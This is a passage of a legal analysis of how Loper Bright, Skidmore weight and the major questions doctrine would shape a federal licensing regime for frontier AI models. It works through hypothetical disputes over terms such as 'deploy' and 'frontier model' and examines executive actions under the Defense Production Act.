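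Loper Bright left in place, as precedents, the older rulings that upheld particular agency actions under Chevron, including Chevron's own ruling on stationary sources. The justices did not decide whether the fishermen had to pay, because they had agreed to consider only whether to keep Chevron. They sent the cases back to the lower courts.

### Skidmore weight

Judges may still consider an agency's reading of a statute. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), which the *Loper Bright* majority endorsed, the weight of that reading depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, the soundness of its reasoning, its consistency over time, and anything else that makes the reading persuasive. Roberts thought a reading especially useful if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the statute and kept to it, and he wrote that one resting on facts within the agency's expertise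 may be especially informative.

Some lawyers call this "Skidmore deference", but Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected to the phrase at oral argument because *Skidmore* concerns the power to persuade, not the power to control. Roman Martinez, who represented one group of fishing companies, told the Supreme Court that a judge who finds the agency persuasive has simply concluded that its reading is the best one. A judge who is not persuaded rules against the agency.

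Under *Skidmore*, a court would be more likely to give weight to an AI agency's reading of an important term if the agency published it within months of the statute, explained how engineers use the word, and then kept to it. But officials would be under pressure to revise their rules as models changed, and each reversal on what the statute means would make a court less likely to trust them. A reading that changed after every election would get little weight.

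### Statutes that give the choice to the agency

The passage in *Loper Bright* that matters most for AI licensing is about statutes that, on their best reading, give an agency discretion. Roberts wrote that Congress has often passed such statutes, and he described three ways it does so.

- Congress can authorize the agency to define a term. One of the opinion's examples comes from nuclear regulation. Certain companies must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of a defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", and Congress left the definition of that phrase to the commission's regulations.
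- Congress can set up the main parts of a program and let the agency fill in the details by rule.
- Congress can use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The EPA, for example, must regulate certain emissions from power plants if it finds that doing so is "appropriate and necessary".

An agency's choice may stand under either deference or delegated discretion, but the two differ in where the agency gets its power to choose. Judges applying *Chevron* inferred that power from a statute's ambiguity, whereas *Loper Bright* requires them to find it in what Congress enacted. The Bullock essay, written shortly before the decision, suggested a law authorizing the Commerce Department to define "frontier model". A court reviewing the department's definition would ask whether it fell within the department's discretion, not whether it was the best possible definition.

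Even Chevron's opponents accepted this. Kavanaugh observed at oral argument that Congress often lets an agency set "reasonable" or "appropriate" limits so the agency can deal with conditions five or ten years later without going back to Congress. Martinez agreed that such words are usually best understood as giving the agency discretion.

After a court finds that Congress has delegated power to an agency, the Supreme Court says the court must still check that the Constitution allows the delegation, determine how far the power extends, and make sure that the agency reasoned properly within those limits. Suppose Congress lets an office define "frontier model". The office could probably choose between a compute threshold and a set of capability tests, but it could not include ordinary spreadsheet programs, because the phrase has some meaning of its own. If the office chose a compute threshold,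 it would have to explain why it chose that number.

Courts will find it harder to tell a flexible word from an unclear one. "Unreasonable risk" probably gives an agency discretion, because the opinion lists "reasonable" as an example of a flexible word. An undefined phrase such as "model of the highest capability" might also give discretion, or a judge might treat it as an ordinary term with one best meaning. Kagan warned that sorting statutes this way would create its own complexities. She recalled that Justice Antonin Scalia had supported Chevron partly because it replaced examining each statute with one general presumption, which he thought more predictable.

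Loper Bright also left uncertain how far a general power to make necessary rules extends. The fisheries statute allowed plans to include other measures "necessary and appropriate" for managing the fishery. The justices did not rule on the observer fees, so they did not decide whether those words authorized the fees. Sponsors of an AI bill would therefore take a risk if they relied on a general clause for a power they considered essential.

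### Applying a legal term to one company

Many disputes over a license would be about whether a statutory term fits a particular company or model. The justices disagreed about how much discretion agencies have in such cases. In the 1940s, the Supreme Court accepted the National Labor Relations Board's decision that the men who sold a publisher's newspapers were its "employees", which allowed them to bargain collectively. It also accepted an agency's finding that a railroad with contracts at several coal mines was not a "producer" of coal.

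Roberts wrote that these decisions concerned how a term applies to specific facts and did not change the rule that courts answer questions of law. Kagan thought the distinction unworkable because people learn what "employee" means largely by deciding whether it covers newsboys and other workers, so an agency that decides those cases also shapes the definition. She wrote that she would be glad if the majority meant to let courts defer when law and fact are mixed, because that would preserve much of Chevron, but she suspected that the majority did not mean this.

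The difference between questions of law and questions of fact could decide lawsuits over an AI agency's decisions. A judge will decide independently whether a statute covers models that score well on tests but needed little computation to train, because that is mostly a question of law. The agency has much more freedom to decide whether a certain model scores as well as the leading systems, because that is mostly a question of fact. Whether that model is therefore "of the highest capability" is partly a question of law and partly one of fact.

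### Justice Kagan's AI statute

Kagan used AI to test the case against Chevron. At the oral argument in January 2024, she asked Martinez to imagine that Congress passes an AI bill that delegates many powers to a new agency or to existing ones. The bill would have gaps, because Congress "can hardly see a week in the future" on this subject. She asked whether Congress would want judges or the agency to fill those gaps when the normal methods of legal interpretation run out. She thought it would want people who know about AI and answer to an elected president. *Supreme Court likely to discard Chevron* (Howe, 2024), a report on the argument, quoted her remark that courts "don't even know what the questions are about AI".

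Martinez replied that Congress would expect courts to find the best interpretation of the law, as they do with any other statute. He said Congress should set the rules for AI and could give agencies some discretion over policy, but courts should interpret the laws it wrote. Gorsuch then asked whether any part of this argument depended on judges making AI policy, and Martinez said it did not.

Kagan returned to the subject in her dissent, where she listed the rules that will "constrain the development of A.I." among the matters on which courts would now play a commanding role. She gave three reasons for preferring agencies:

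- Agencies have technical knowledge. The Food and Drug Administration regulates proteins as biological products and may have to decide whether a certain chain of amino acids counts as one. Kagan doubted that many judges would feel confident answering that question.
- Agencies have experience with the whole program. Wildlife officials who must decide whether a group of squirrels is a "distinct" population have already applied the word to other animals.
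- Some gaps require a choice between competing goals. Congress ordered officials to restore the "natural quiet" of the Grand Canyon substantially, and somebody has to decide how many sightseeing flights that permits. Agency officials report to the president, whereas judges do not answer to voters.

She also argued that Congress had accepted the arrangement. Over four decades it had passed or renewed hundreds of statutes while knowing about Chevron, and she knew of only two provisions in which it had chosen a different rule.

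The majority answered that judges routinely decide technical cases with help from the parties, outside experts and the agency itself. A court can give great weight to what the agency knows without letting the agency decide the question. Roberts added that Chevron applied even when a question had little to do with technical expertise. Martinez had made a similar point at oral argument, where he doubted that Congress expected the fisheries agency to decide who pays for the observers. Roberts also wrote that interpreting an unclear statute is legal work and does not become policymaking just because an agency is involved.

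Kagan's argument is strongest when a statute doesn't settle the question, as with the number of flights over the Grand Canyon. Calling one number the best reading of "natural quiet" presents a policy choice as a legal conclusion. However, a judge following *Loper Bright* could avoid this by finding that Congress used a flexible phrase and left the number to the agency. The majority is more convincing on questions such as the observer fees, where biologists know no more than judges about what Congress decided.

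The dispute also complicates the limited-government argument about accountability. Bakst and other critics object that agency officials are unelected, but so are federal judges, who serve for life. The critics have to answer that a judge enforces a decision elected legislators already made. That works well if the statute contains such a decision, but the judge has much less to enforce if lawmakers agreed on a vague phrase because they could not agree on anything clearer.

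Kagan's hypothetical bill contained both express delegations and gaps, and the justices disagreed only about the gaps. If Congress anticipates a question and assigns it to the agency, judges on both sides would respect that choice within constitutional limits, but the drafters of an AI statute cannot anticipate every question.

### Does a company "deploy" a model that it uses only internally?

Suppose Congress requires a license before a company "deploys" a frontier model, without defining the word. Another provision requires a company that deploys a model to give each customer a summary of its safety tests. A company finishes a powerful model and doesn't offer it to anyone outside, but runs thousands of copies to write software and do AI research. The licensing office has issued a rule, after notice and comment, that defines deploying a model as putting it to regular use inside or outside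 the company. The office demands that the company get a license, and the company sues. Assume the major questions doctrine does not apply.

Each side has a plausible reading. Engineers often speak of deploying software on a company's own systems, which supports the office. The provision about customers suggests that Congress was thinking of models that companies sell, but the office can answer that this provision has no effect when there are no customers.

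Under Chevron, the office would win. At the first step, the judge would probably find that Congress did not clearly answer the question, since "deploy" can cover internal use and the provision about customers does not rule it out. At the second step, the judge would accept the office's reading because it is reasonable. A later administration could read the word to cover only sales, and it would probably win too.

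Under *Loper Bright*, the judge has to choose the better reading, however close the question is. In Martinez's example, a judge who is 52 percent confident in one interpretation cannot decide that the law gives no answer and leave the rest to the agency. Here the company should win narrowly, because the only provision that describes what a deploying company must do assumes that the company has customers. Another judge could reasonably disagree.

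The office's best hope is for a court to give its reading Skidmore weight. A careful survey showing that the industry already used "deploy" for internal systems when Congress passed the statute bears directly on what the word meant. Evidence that internal use is dangerous is less useful, because it shows that Congress had good reason to cover internal use, not that it did. An expert agency will often have much more evidence about danger than about what a statute's words mean.

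Now suppose Congress had added one sentence: "The Office shall define 'deploy' by rule." The provision about customers no longer settles the case, because Congress has left the definition to the office. The judge asks whether the definition stays within the power Congress granted. Regular internal use is close enough to the ordinary sense of "deploy" to qualify. A rule that counted the start of a training run as deployment probably would not qualify, since nobody can use a model before it exists. The office wins if it has also dealt sensibly with the main objections, such as that a company needs to run a model internally to test its safety.

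A later office could narrow the definition again if it gave good reasons. Express delegation therefore brings back much of the instability that Gorsuch disliked about Chevron. Congress could prevent this by writing into the statute that "deploy" includes internal use. The office would then win the lawsuit, and no later administration could change the answer by rule. That version leaves officials the least discretion, but it also prevents them from correcting the definition if it turns out to be bad.

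### How courts have applied the ruling

*The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025), by a University of Kansas law professor, examines the decision's first six months, from June 28 to December 27, 2024. Courts cited *Loper Bright* more than 400 times in that period. The study covers every citing case from the Supreme Court (10), the federal appeals courts (111) and the state courts (28), along with 121 federal district court cases that seriously discussed the decision. It leaves out about 150 district court cases that mostly mentioned it in passing, for example to note that *Chevron* was no longer good law.

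The lower federal courts struck down almost 84 percent of the new rules they reviewed but upheld more than 60 percent of other agency actions, such as orders in individual cases. Judges also disagreed about how much weight to give an agency's interpretation under *Skidmore*, and the Supreme Court gave them no further guidance during those months.

The 84 percent figure does not measure the effect of *Loper Bright*. Craig thinks courts would probably have overturned many of the same rules anyway, although the decision made it easier. The sample contains only rules that somebody thought worth challenging, and the decisions in it are not independent of one another, because several courts reviewed the same Education Department rule on sex discrimination. It also covers only six months, and the first cases to reach judgment may not resemble later ones.

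An AI licensing agency would define its terms and thresholds in rules and grant or refuse permits in orders. If courts continue to be harder on new rules than on orders, officials will have a reason to write fewer rules and develop policy one permit at a time. Critics of agency power would not welcome this, because they worry about favoritism in individual permit decisions.

Kagan cited an earlier study which found that Chevron made judges agree more often and reduced the influence of their political views. Roberts was not persuaded, since judges who follow a rule that favors the agency will naturally tend to agree that the agency wins. Even so, the outcome of a close case about an AI statute may now depend more on which judges hear it.

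### Whether Loper Bright rules out an expert AI agency

Loper Bright does not prevent Congress from creating an agency, staffing it with experts and requiring companies to get its permission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the opinion's examples of delegation, is a licensing agency. Whether a model has passed a safety test is not a question of law, so courts still review an agency's decision on it deferentially.

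Commentators disagree about how much the decision matters short of that. Dean Ball thought its effect on AI would be smaller than many people feared. At the oral argument, Chief Justice Roberts suggested that overruling Chevron might change relatively little because the Supreme Court had not relied on it for years. Martinez, who wanted Chevron overruled, replied that the issue still came up often in the lower courts. The Congressional Research Service also expected most of the effect to be in the lower courts. It thought agencies might lose more cases, but judges could limit those losses by giving more Skidmore weight or by finding more readily that Congress had delegated a choice.

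Bullock expected the end of Chevron to matter more for AI than for most subjects, because courts had been especially deferential to agencies on technical questions in fast-changing fields. Agencies might also stop adopting bold readings of statutes that they did not expect to survive in court. The effect would be greatest where officials apply an old statute to AI. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, relies on a 1938 ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices, which Congress could not have written with AI in mind.

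These views are compatible because they concern different statutes. Loper Bright greatly limits an agency that stretches an old or vague law to cover AI, but it has much less effect on a new agency with carefully drafted powers. Supporters of licensing therefore cannot count on an agency to repair a poorly written statute through interpretation, though they can ask Congress to give the agency the discretion it will need.

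They could also ask Congress to order courts to accept the agency's reasonable readings, which would restore Chevron for that one statute. Bullock thought Congress could probably do this. Martinez told the justices that it could not, because Congress may not tell courts how to interpret a law, just as it may not tell the president how to use the veto. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed in a separate opinion that such deference is unconstitutional even if a statute requires it. The majority left the question open. A clause that lets the agency define particular terms is safer because the majority expressly approved that method.

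Drafting such clauses is politically difficult because vague wording can win votes, as it did for the Telecommunications Act. Under Chevron, lawmakers who wanted a strong regulator could accept a vague phrase and expect the agency to read it broadly. Now a judge interprets the phrase and may read it narrowly. To be sure that an AI agency can regulate internal use, its supporters have to write a bill that either says so or expressly gives the agency the power to decide, and opponents can see that provision and vote against it.

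## When an AI rule is a major question and what counts as clear authorization

After *Loper Bright*, an agency usually wins a dispute over a statute's meaning if its reading is the best one. But under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must also show that Congress clearly authorized it. Deciding which advanced AI models companies may train or release is very likely such a power, so a licensing agency's authority would depend heavily on what judges accept as clear authorization.

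### The doctrine's two questions

The Supreme Court formally adopted the major questions doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Congress had told the EPA to base its power plant limits on the "best system of emission reduction", and the Court rejected the agency's view that this phrase allowed it to move the whole country away from coal. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Court ruled against the secretary of education, who had canceled $430 billion in student debt under a law that let him "waive or modify" the rules of student aid programs during a national emergency.

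The government's readings had some basis, since closing coal plants does reduce emissions. But Chief Justice Roberts reasoned in *West Virginia* that the Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, and that Congress does not usually hand over such important powers in vague language.

Louis Capozzi, the solicitor general of Missouri, defends the major questions doctrine. In *Agency Enforcement Proceedings and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), he divides it into two questions. A judge first asks whether the agency is claiming a major power and, if so, then asks whether Congress clearly authorized it. A licensing rule can therefore raise a major question and still be lawful.

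Sometimes a judge does not need to decide whether a rule raises a major question or whether Congress clearly authorized it. Dissenting in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case about tariffs, Justice Brett Kavanaugh pointed out that the major questions doctrine makes a difference only if the government would otherwise win. If the statute's words do not cover the claimed power, the government loses on an ordinary reading.

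### Signs that a claimed power is major

The justices have never set an amount of money or a number of companies that makes a question major. Their opinions rely on several signs:

- Cost. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped landlords from evicting tenants during the COVID-19 pandemic, at a cost of nearly $50 billion. In *West Virginia* the Court mentioned billions of dollars in compliance costs.
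- Political dispute. When an attorney general tried to stop doctors from prescribing drugs for assisted suicide, the Court noted the "earnest and profound debate" over the subject. Judges are also more skeptical if Congress has repeatedly declined to pass a bill granting the power.
- Novelty. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) imposed a vaccine mandate on 84 million people in 2021. It had never adopted a broad public health rule of this kind in its half century of existence.
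- An old or obscure provision. The EPA's authority in *West Virginia* came from what the Court called a "previously little-used backwater" of the statute.
- Poor fit with the agency's expertise. The CDC specializes in public health, but its eviction order regulated housing.

The justices disagree about which of the two questions each sign helps to answer. Kavanaugh uses economic and political significance to decide whether a question is major, then uses the other signs to decide whether general words count as clear authorization. In the tariff case, Roberts used cost and novelty together as reasons to doubt that Congress had granted the power. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, found that he relied more on the breadth of the claimed power than on its novelty, but went through the same factors as earlier decisions.

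### A clear-statement rule or a way of reading in context

The justices who accept the major questions doctrine disagree about what it is. Justice Neil Gorsuch considers it a clear-statement rule, which requires Congress to speak clearly to achieve a certain result. Courts use such rules elsewhere, for example before they apply a law retroactively. In his view, the rule protects Article I of the Constitution, which gives all federal legislative power to Congress. A judge who applies the rule may have to reject the most natural reading of a statute because it is not clear enough.

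Justice Amy Coney Barrett thinks the major questions doctrine is part of ordinary reading. She gives the example of a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days and a night in a hotel. The trip is fun, but most people would say it went beyond the instruction, because they understand the words in light of what parents usually ask of babysitters. Likewise, a reader of a statute knows that the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress, and so expects Congress to make the most important decisions itself.

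Gorsuch replied that the example supports his own view. If one parent had said the same words to the other, the trip might have been fine. He argued that the babysitter needed clearer permission because she was using someone else's authority, and that federal agencies do too for the same reason. Barrett objected that a judge who passes over the most natural reading is making policy. She also asked why courts should get in the way if the Constitution allows Congress to delegate a power.

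Percentages can illustrate the difference between Barrett's and Gorsuch's approaches, though courts don't use them. Suppose a judge looks only at the words of an AI statute and thinks it 65 percent likely that they let an agency require permits for training. Under Barrett's approach, the judge then considers that Congress usually makes such large decisions itself. The agency loses if this lowers the estimate to 40 percent, but wins if other parts of the statute support it and the estimate ends at 60 percent. Under Gorsuch's approach, the judge should rule against the agency even at 60 percent, because a reading with that much doubt is not clear.

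A bill's drafters can satisfy both Gorsuch and Barrett by naming the power the bill grants, and neither justice requires a particular word. Gorsuch wrote that "tariff", "duty" or a phrase such as "tax on imported goods" would have been enough in the tariff case. By the same reasoning, "permit", "license" or "approval before training" would be enough in an AI statute. The two justices might disagree about a statute that lets an agency require "appropriate safeguards at every stage of development". Barrett has written that less obvious clues can be enough, and "every stage" might be one, but Gorsuch would probably find those words too general to support a permit requirement.

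### How the justices divided over tariffs

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. In 2025 President Trump used it to impose tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner, and the total rate on most Chinese goods at one point reached 145 percent. The government collected more than $200 billion. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the act does not authorize tariffs.

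All six justices in the majority agreed on several ordinary reasons. The act never mentions tariffs or duties, and the government could not name any other federal law in which the power to "regulate" includes the power to tax. When Congress lets presidents set tariffs, it says so and usually adds limits. One statute caps them at 15 percent and 150 days.

Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought it unnecessary because the president lost under the normal rules of interpretation. Kavanaugh, dissenting with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, accepted the doctrine but thought the president had met its test. President Nixon had imposed tariffs in 1971, and his lawyers had defended them under identical words in an earlier law. An appeals court upheld those tariffs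 two years before Congress reused the words in the 1977 act.

Six justices therefore accept the doctrine in some form, but only three applied it in this case, and those three do not agree on what it is. The law professor Ronald Levin argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) that the doctrine now looks "more tenuous". He found nothing in Roberts's opinion to suggest that the result would have been different without it, and he calls Barrett's support for it nominal at best. *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, also focuses on the split among the conservative justices rather than the press's praise for the ruling.

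Levin may be right about the Supreme Court's direction, but lower courts still have to follow *West Virginia* and *Nebraska*, in which a majority endorsed the doctrine, so an AI agency could not assume that it was fading. The agency would also have trouble predicting how the doctrine would apply to a new case. In the tariff case, Gorsuch and Kavanaugh examined the same four signs, but Kavanaugh thought all four favored the president and Gorsuch thought three counted against him.

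### Whether national security cases are different

Supporters of AI licensing often present it as a defense against biological weapons and cyberattacks, so they would benefit if the major questions doctrine did not apply to national security. Kavanaugh argued that it does not in his concurrence in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about a federal fund for telephone and internet service. He wrote that the doctrine does not reflect what Congress ordinarily intends in national security and foreign policy, where he thinks Congress usually wants the president to have enough flexibility to protect the country. If so, judges have no reason to read broad wording in those statutes narrowly.

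In his tariff dissent, Kavanaugh wrote that the Court had never applied the major questions doctrine to a foreign affairs statute. Roberts refused to exempt tariffs because the Constitution gives the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone. He also rejected the government's argument that emergency statutes should be exempt. But he agreed that Congress may want to give the president considerable flexibility in many national security matters, and he did not decide how the doctrine applies to other powers that affect foreign affairs.

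Gorsuch would relax the major questions doctrine only where the president has constitutional power of his own, such as command of the armed forces. He warned that a broad exception could cover almost anything. Climate change and the pandemic were global problems, yet the Court had applied the doctrine to the EPA's coal rule and OSHA's vaccine mandate.

An AI permit requirement would be hard to classify. A rule against sending model weights to a foreign army is close to traditional foreign affairs. A permit to sell a model to American hospitals is much further from it, even if the purpose is to keep terrorists from misusing the model. Kavanaugh argued for exempting the tariffs partly because they applied only to foreign goods, under a statute that expressly concerned foreign affairs. But he also mentioned national security in his 2025 opinion, which an AI agency could quote. Under Gorsuch's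 test, the agency would have to show that the president already has some constitutional power over private AI development in peacetime, which would be difficult.

Only three justices, including Kavanaugh, were on his side in the tariff case. An agency that relied on a national security exception would be taking a large risk that Congress could avoid by naming the power in the statute.

### Old statutes and purpose-built statutes

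Mark and Scher think an AI approval system needs new legislation, partly because of the major questions doctrine. The power to approve AI has the signs of a major power, which supports their view. It would control the main products of some of the country's largest companies. Members of Congress have also debated licensing since 2023 without enacting it, so an agency that claimed the power under an existing law would seem to be taking what Congress had not granted.

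Suppose OSHA, which is responsible for "safe and healthful working conditions", barred employers from using frontier models without a federal permit on the grounds that an unsafe model could harm workers. OSHA's statute dates from 1970 and does not mention AI, and the agency has never licensed software and has no special knowledge of it. A judge could accept that some models endanger workers and still find that Congress had never clearly given OSHA the power to require such permits.

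In the earlier example, by contrast, the Office of Frontier AI has a statute that requires a permit before release. The economic stakes are the same, so the power is still major. But the text expressly grants it, and the signs that counted against OSHA don't count against the Office, because the permit requirement is the main provision of a recent law and Congress created the Office to review models.

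Such a statute would not have to list every measure the Office might take. Mark and Scher think Congress could let agencies make flexible rules under an approval system. In a 2019 opinion that Capozzi quotes, Kavanaugh described two ways for Congress to give an agency authority over a major question. Congress can decide the question itself and leave the agency to regulate and enforce, as it would by requiring permits for release. Or it can expressly assign the decision to the agency, for example by letting the Office decide whether companies also need permits for training. The second way leaves the agency more discretion, so it is more exposed to a nondelegation challenge.

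General statutory language can also support a major measure that resembles the agency's usual work. In 2022, the year the Court blocked OSHA's vaccine mandate, it upheld another one for millions of health care workers in *Biden v. Missouri*. The statute let the health department set safety requirements for health care facilities and didn't mention vaccines. But states commonly required health care workers to be vaccinated, and the department regularly required them to take other precautions. By the same reasoning, an Office that licenses dangerous models could probably require a company to protect them from theft, even if its statute never mentioned cybersecurity.

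A purpose-built statute also becomes outdated. If the Office used its permits in 2050 to control a technology that nobody had thought of when the statute passed, the companies would make the same arguments that OSHA would face today.

### Three hard cases under a catastrophic-risk statute

Even a statute written for AI leaves disputes about how far the agency's power extends. Suppose Congress requires a permit to release a frontier model and lets the Office define "frontier model" by rule. Under this statute, the Office must refuse a permit if the release would create a significant risk of killing at least 1,000 people. It may also attach permit conditions that are "necessary to protect public safety".

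The Office first announces that it will never allow anyone to publish a frontier model's weights, because nobody can recall weights once others have copied them. This is probably a major question, since the ban would end one way of distributing the most advanced models. The Office can point out that publishing weights is a kind of release and that Congress told it to refuse dangerous releases.

Developers could answer with an 1857 Alabama case that Gorsuch cited in his tariff opinion. The town of Cahaba had the power under its charter to license liquor sellers, and it charged $1,000 for a license. The court held that such a high price amounted to a ban on liquor and that the charter had not expressly authorized one.

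The Office has a better argument than Cahaba did if it examines each model. If its testers find that a user could retrain an open model to help make a deadly virus, the Office is applying the statute when it refuses a license. A blanket ban would also cover models that the Office has never tested and that might pass. A court would therefore be more likely to uphold a strict test that few open models can pass than a ban on publishing any of them. Congress could remove the doubt by expressly authorizing the Office to prohibit open release.

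Next, the Office adds a condition to every permit that bars the developer from selling the model to an employer that plans to replace more than a tenth of its staff. The Office argues that mass unemployment threatens public safety because it could lead to violence. This is a major policy choice with almost no support in the statute, which is about deadly catastrophes. The Office has experts on pathogens and computer security but may have nobody who studies wages. The Office would probably lose on an ordinary reading of the statute, so the justices' disagreement over the doctrine would not matter. Dean Ball worried that professions threatened by AI would seek protection from a central regulator, and a court that enforced this statute's limits would prevent some of that.

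The result would be less certain if the conditions could protect "public safety and economic security". It might then be reasonable to read the bill as allowing limits on job losses, and the doctrine could decide the case. Gorsuch would probably call the phrase too general to give the Office control over employment. Supporters who want the agency to deal with unemployment would need to say so in the bill, and they would lose votes by doing so.

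In the last case, the Office's first rule covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and eight companies need permits. Five years later, the Office lowers the threshold to 10^23, one thousandth of the original figure, and 3,000 companies need permits. If each company spends $2 million a year on compliance, total annual spending rises from $16 million to $6 billion.

The new rule resembles one that the Supreme Court rejected in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014). The EPA had read the Clean Air Act as letting it regulate millions of small sources of greenhouse gases, including shops, schools and churches. The Office is in a stronger position because Congress expressly let it define "frontier model", but the phrase still limits what it can regulate. If the phrase means the most capable models of the day, it probably does not cover the products of 3,000 companies.

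Better algorithms may have made a 10^23 model as dangerous as a 10^26 model once was. If Congress had defined frontier models by what they can do, the Office could argue that it was still regulating the same danger, which had spread. This is a good textual argument, but a judge might still doubt that lawmakers who expected to license a few large companies had agreed to license thousands of small ones. The Office would be much safer if the statute explicitly allowed it to lower the threshold when smaller models become dangerous, however many companies this affects.

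### Whether the doctrine reaches a single permit denial

Most major questions cases have been about rules. A permit denial affects one company, so an agency might try to avoid the doctrine by making policy through individual decisions. Capozzi argues that the doctrine should apply to those decisions too, because an agency interprets the same statute when it decides a case as when it makes a rule, and it can use either to claim a power that Congress never gave it. He adds that individual decisions usually give the public less notice and less chance to comment.

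His closest precedent to a permit denial is *Kent v. Dulles* (1958). The State Department refused a man a passport because it suspected him of being a Communist. The law gave the secretary of state broad power over passports, but the Supreme Court read it narrowly and held that the secretary could not refuse one for that reason. More recently, a federal appeals court relied partly on the major questions doctrine when it ruled for Tesla against the National Labor Relations Board, which had decided that Tesla could not require workers to wear its uniform in place of union shirts. The court thought the board's reasoning would make all company uniforms presumptively unlawful.

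Todd Phillips and Beau Baumann, whose 2024 article Capozzi answers, would limit the doctrine to rules. They argue that a single enforcement case applies existing law to one party under a court's supervision and is less important than a rule. Capozzi replies that courts look at the whole power an agency claims. In *West Virginia*, the justices noted that the EPA's theory would have let the agency close every coal and gas plant, although it had not tried to.

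Capozzi is more convincing on this last point than on precedent. *Kent* was partly about the constitutional freedom to travel, and the Court decided it long before the modern doctrine existed. A judge could accept *Kent* and still doubt that it has much bearing on economic regulation. But it would be strange if the Office could not adopt a rule against models that eliminate jobs, yet could refuse them one at a time for the same reason.

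Whether the major questions doctrine applies to a permit denial depends on the Office's reason for it. A developer should be able to invoke the doctrine if the Office refuses a model because it would put accountants out of work, since the Office would then be claiming a power over employment. But if the Office refuses a model because a test showed that it helps people make nerve gas, it is using the power that Congress gave it. The statute clearly authorizes that refusal, even if it costs the developer $20 billion. The developer would have to argue that the test was unreliable or that the Office ignored contrary evidence, and a court would consider those arguments under arbitrary-and-capricious review.

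Phillips and Baumann acknowledge that limiting the major questions doctrine to rules would give agencies another reason to avoid rulemaking, besides the court losses Craig counted. Critics who fear favoritism in permit decisions therefore have good reason to prefer Capozzi's view.

### The dispute over whether courts should have such a doctrine

Kagan has made the main case against the doctrine. In *West Virginia*, as in her defense of *Chevron*, she argued that Congress delegates in broad words so that agencies can deal with problems nobody predicted. In her view, the Court has used the doctrine to cancel powers that Congress granted.

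The doctrine's vagueness makes this worse. A company can usually find some sign that a costly new rule is major, and the agency cannot know in advance how much weight a judge will give that sign. Officials may then avoid measures that Congress would have wanted them to take.

Gorsuch calls the doctrine "pro-Congress". Presidents and their officials have strong reasons to find new powers in old laws, and Congress struggles to take a power back once a court has approved it. The president can veto the repeal, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. If a court wrongly denies an agency a power, Congress can grant it by an ordinary law. Capozzi adds that the doctrine discourages lawmakers from deliberately using vague language to pass difficult decisions to someone else. Like Bakst, he thinks policy is more stable when Congress makes it.

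The difference between the two mistakes is smaller than it sounds. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate if everyone votes, while most ordinary bills need 60 to end debate. The difference is larger in the House, where an override takes 290 votes and an ordinary bill takes 218. Gorsuch's argument also leaves out what may happen while Congress is deciding. If an agency lacks the power to stop a model that can help cause an epidemic, a law passed two years later may be too late. If the agency wrongly stops a harmless model for two years, the public loses the model's benefits and the developer may lose its business, but most of that harm is easier to repair.

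The defense works best against an agency such as OSHA in the earlier example, which would be using a workplace law to control a new industry. It is weaker when Congress has written a statute about AI and deliberately left room for judgment. A strict clear-statement rule would then cause the most trouble in an unforeseen emergency, because lawmakers could not have named the powers needed to respond. Congress can partly solve this by expressly authorizing the agency to act against new dangers of comparable severity. Barrett would probably give such a clause its natural meaning, while Gorsuch might still ask whether it was specific enough for the power the agency claimed.

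## Federal control of AI models without a licensing statute

Two administrations have tried to control frontier models under laws Congress passed for other purposes. In 2023 President Biden used a law about military supplies to require developers to report on their models. In June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to two models Anthropic had just released, and the company shut both models off worldwide for 18 days.

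### Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act

Biden's Executive Order 14110 required AI companies to report their training runs, the results of their red-team tests (in which testers try to make a model misbehave), who held their models' weights, and how those weights were protected. The requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that had filed its reports could release its model without federal permission. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

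A president can give orders to federal agencies but generally needs a statute to impose duties on private companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Mark and Scher examined four of its provisions, all in title 50 of the U.S. Code:

- Section 4511 lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities. On a generous reading, the president could tell cloud companies to serve vetted customers first or to refuse unvetted ones. But Congress wrote the provision to secure supplies, whereas a licensing official keeps a product off the market.
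- Section 4512 makes it a crime to hoard materials that the president has designated as scarce. Advanced chips might qualify. Model weights would not, because anyone who has them can copy them.
- Section 4554 gives the president broad authority to carry out the act, but only for the act's own purposes.
- Section 4555 lets the government demand information. This is the closest fit for Biden's reporting rule, but a power to collect reports does not include a power to stop a release.

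Mark and Scher cite *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a brief from the free-market Mercatus Center, for the criticism that Biden used the act improperly. They also object that the act deals with shortages and present emergencies, while Biden wanted to prevent AI disasters that had not happened. A president who used it to approve models would also have to delegate enforcement to an agency, and that delegation would probably fail the test for clear authorization. Nobody challenged Biden's order before Trump revoked it, so no court ruled on these arguments. Mark and Scher still consider the act too risky a basis for licensing.

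The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* also objects, on limited-government grounds, that stretching an emergency power puts its legitimate uses at risk. It urges Congress to consider reforms before renewing the Defense Production Act. Congress regularly has that chance because the act expires unless extended. The extension in force in early 2026 ran through September of that year, according to Lawfare, a legal affairs publication.

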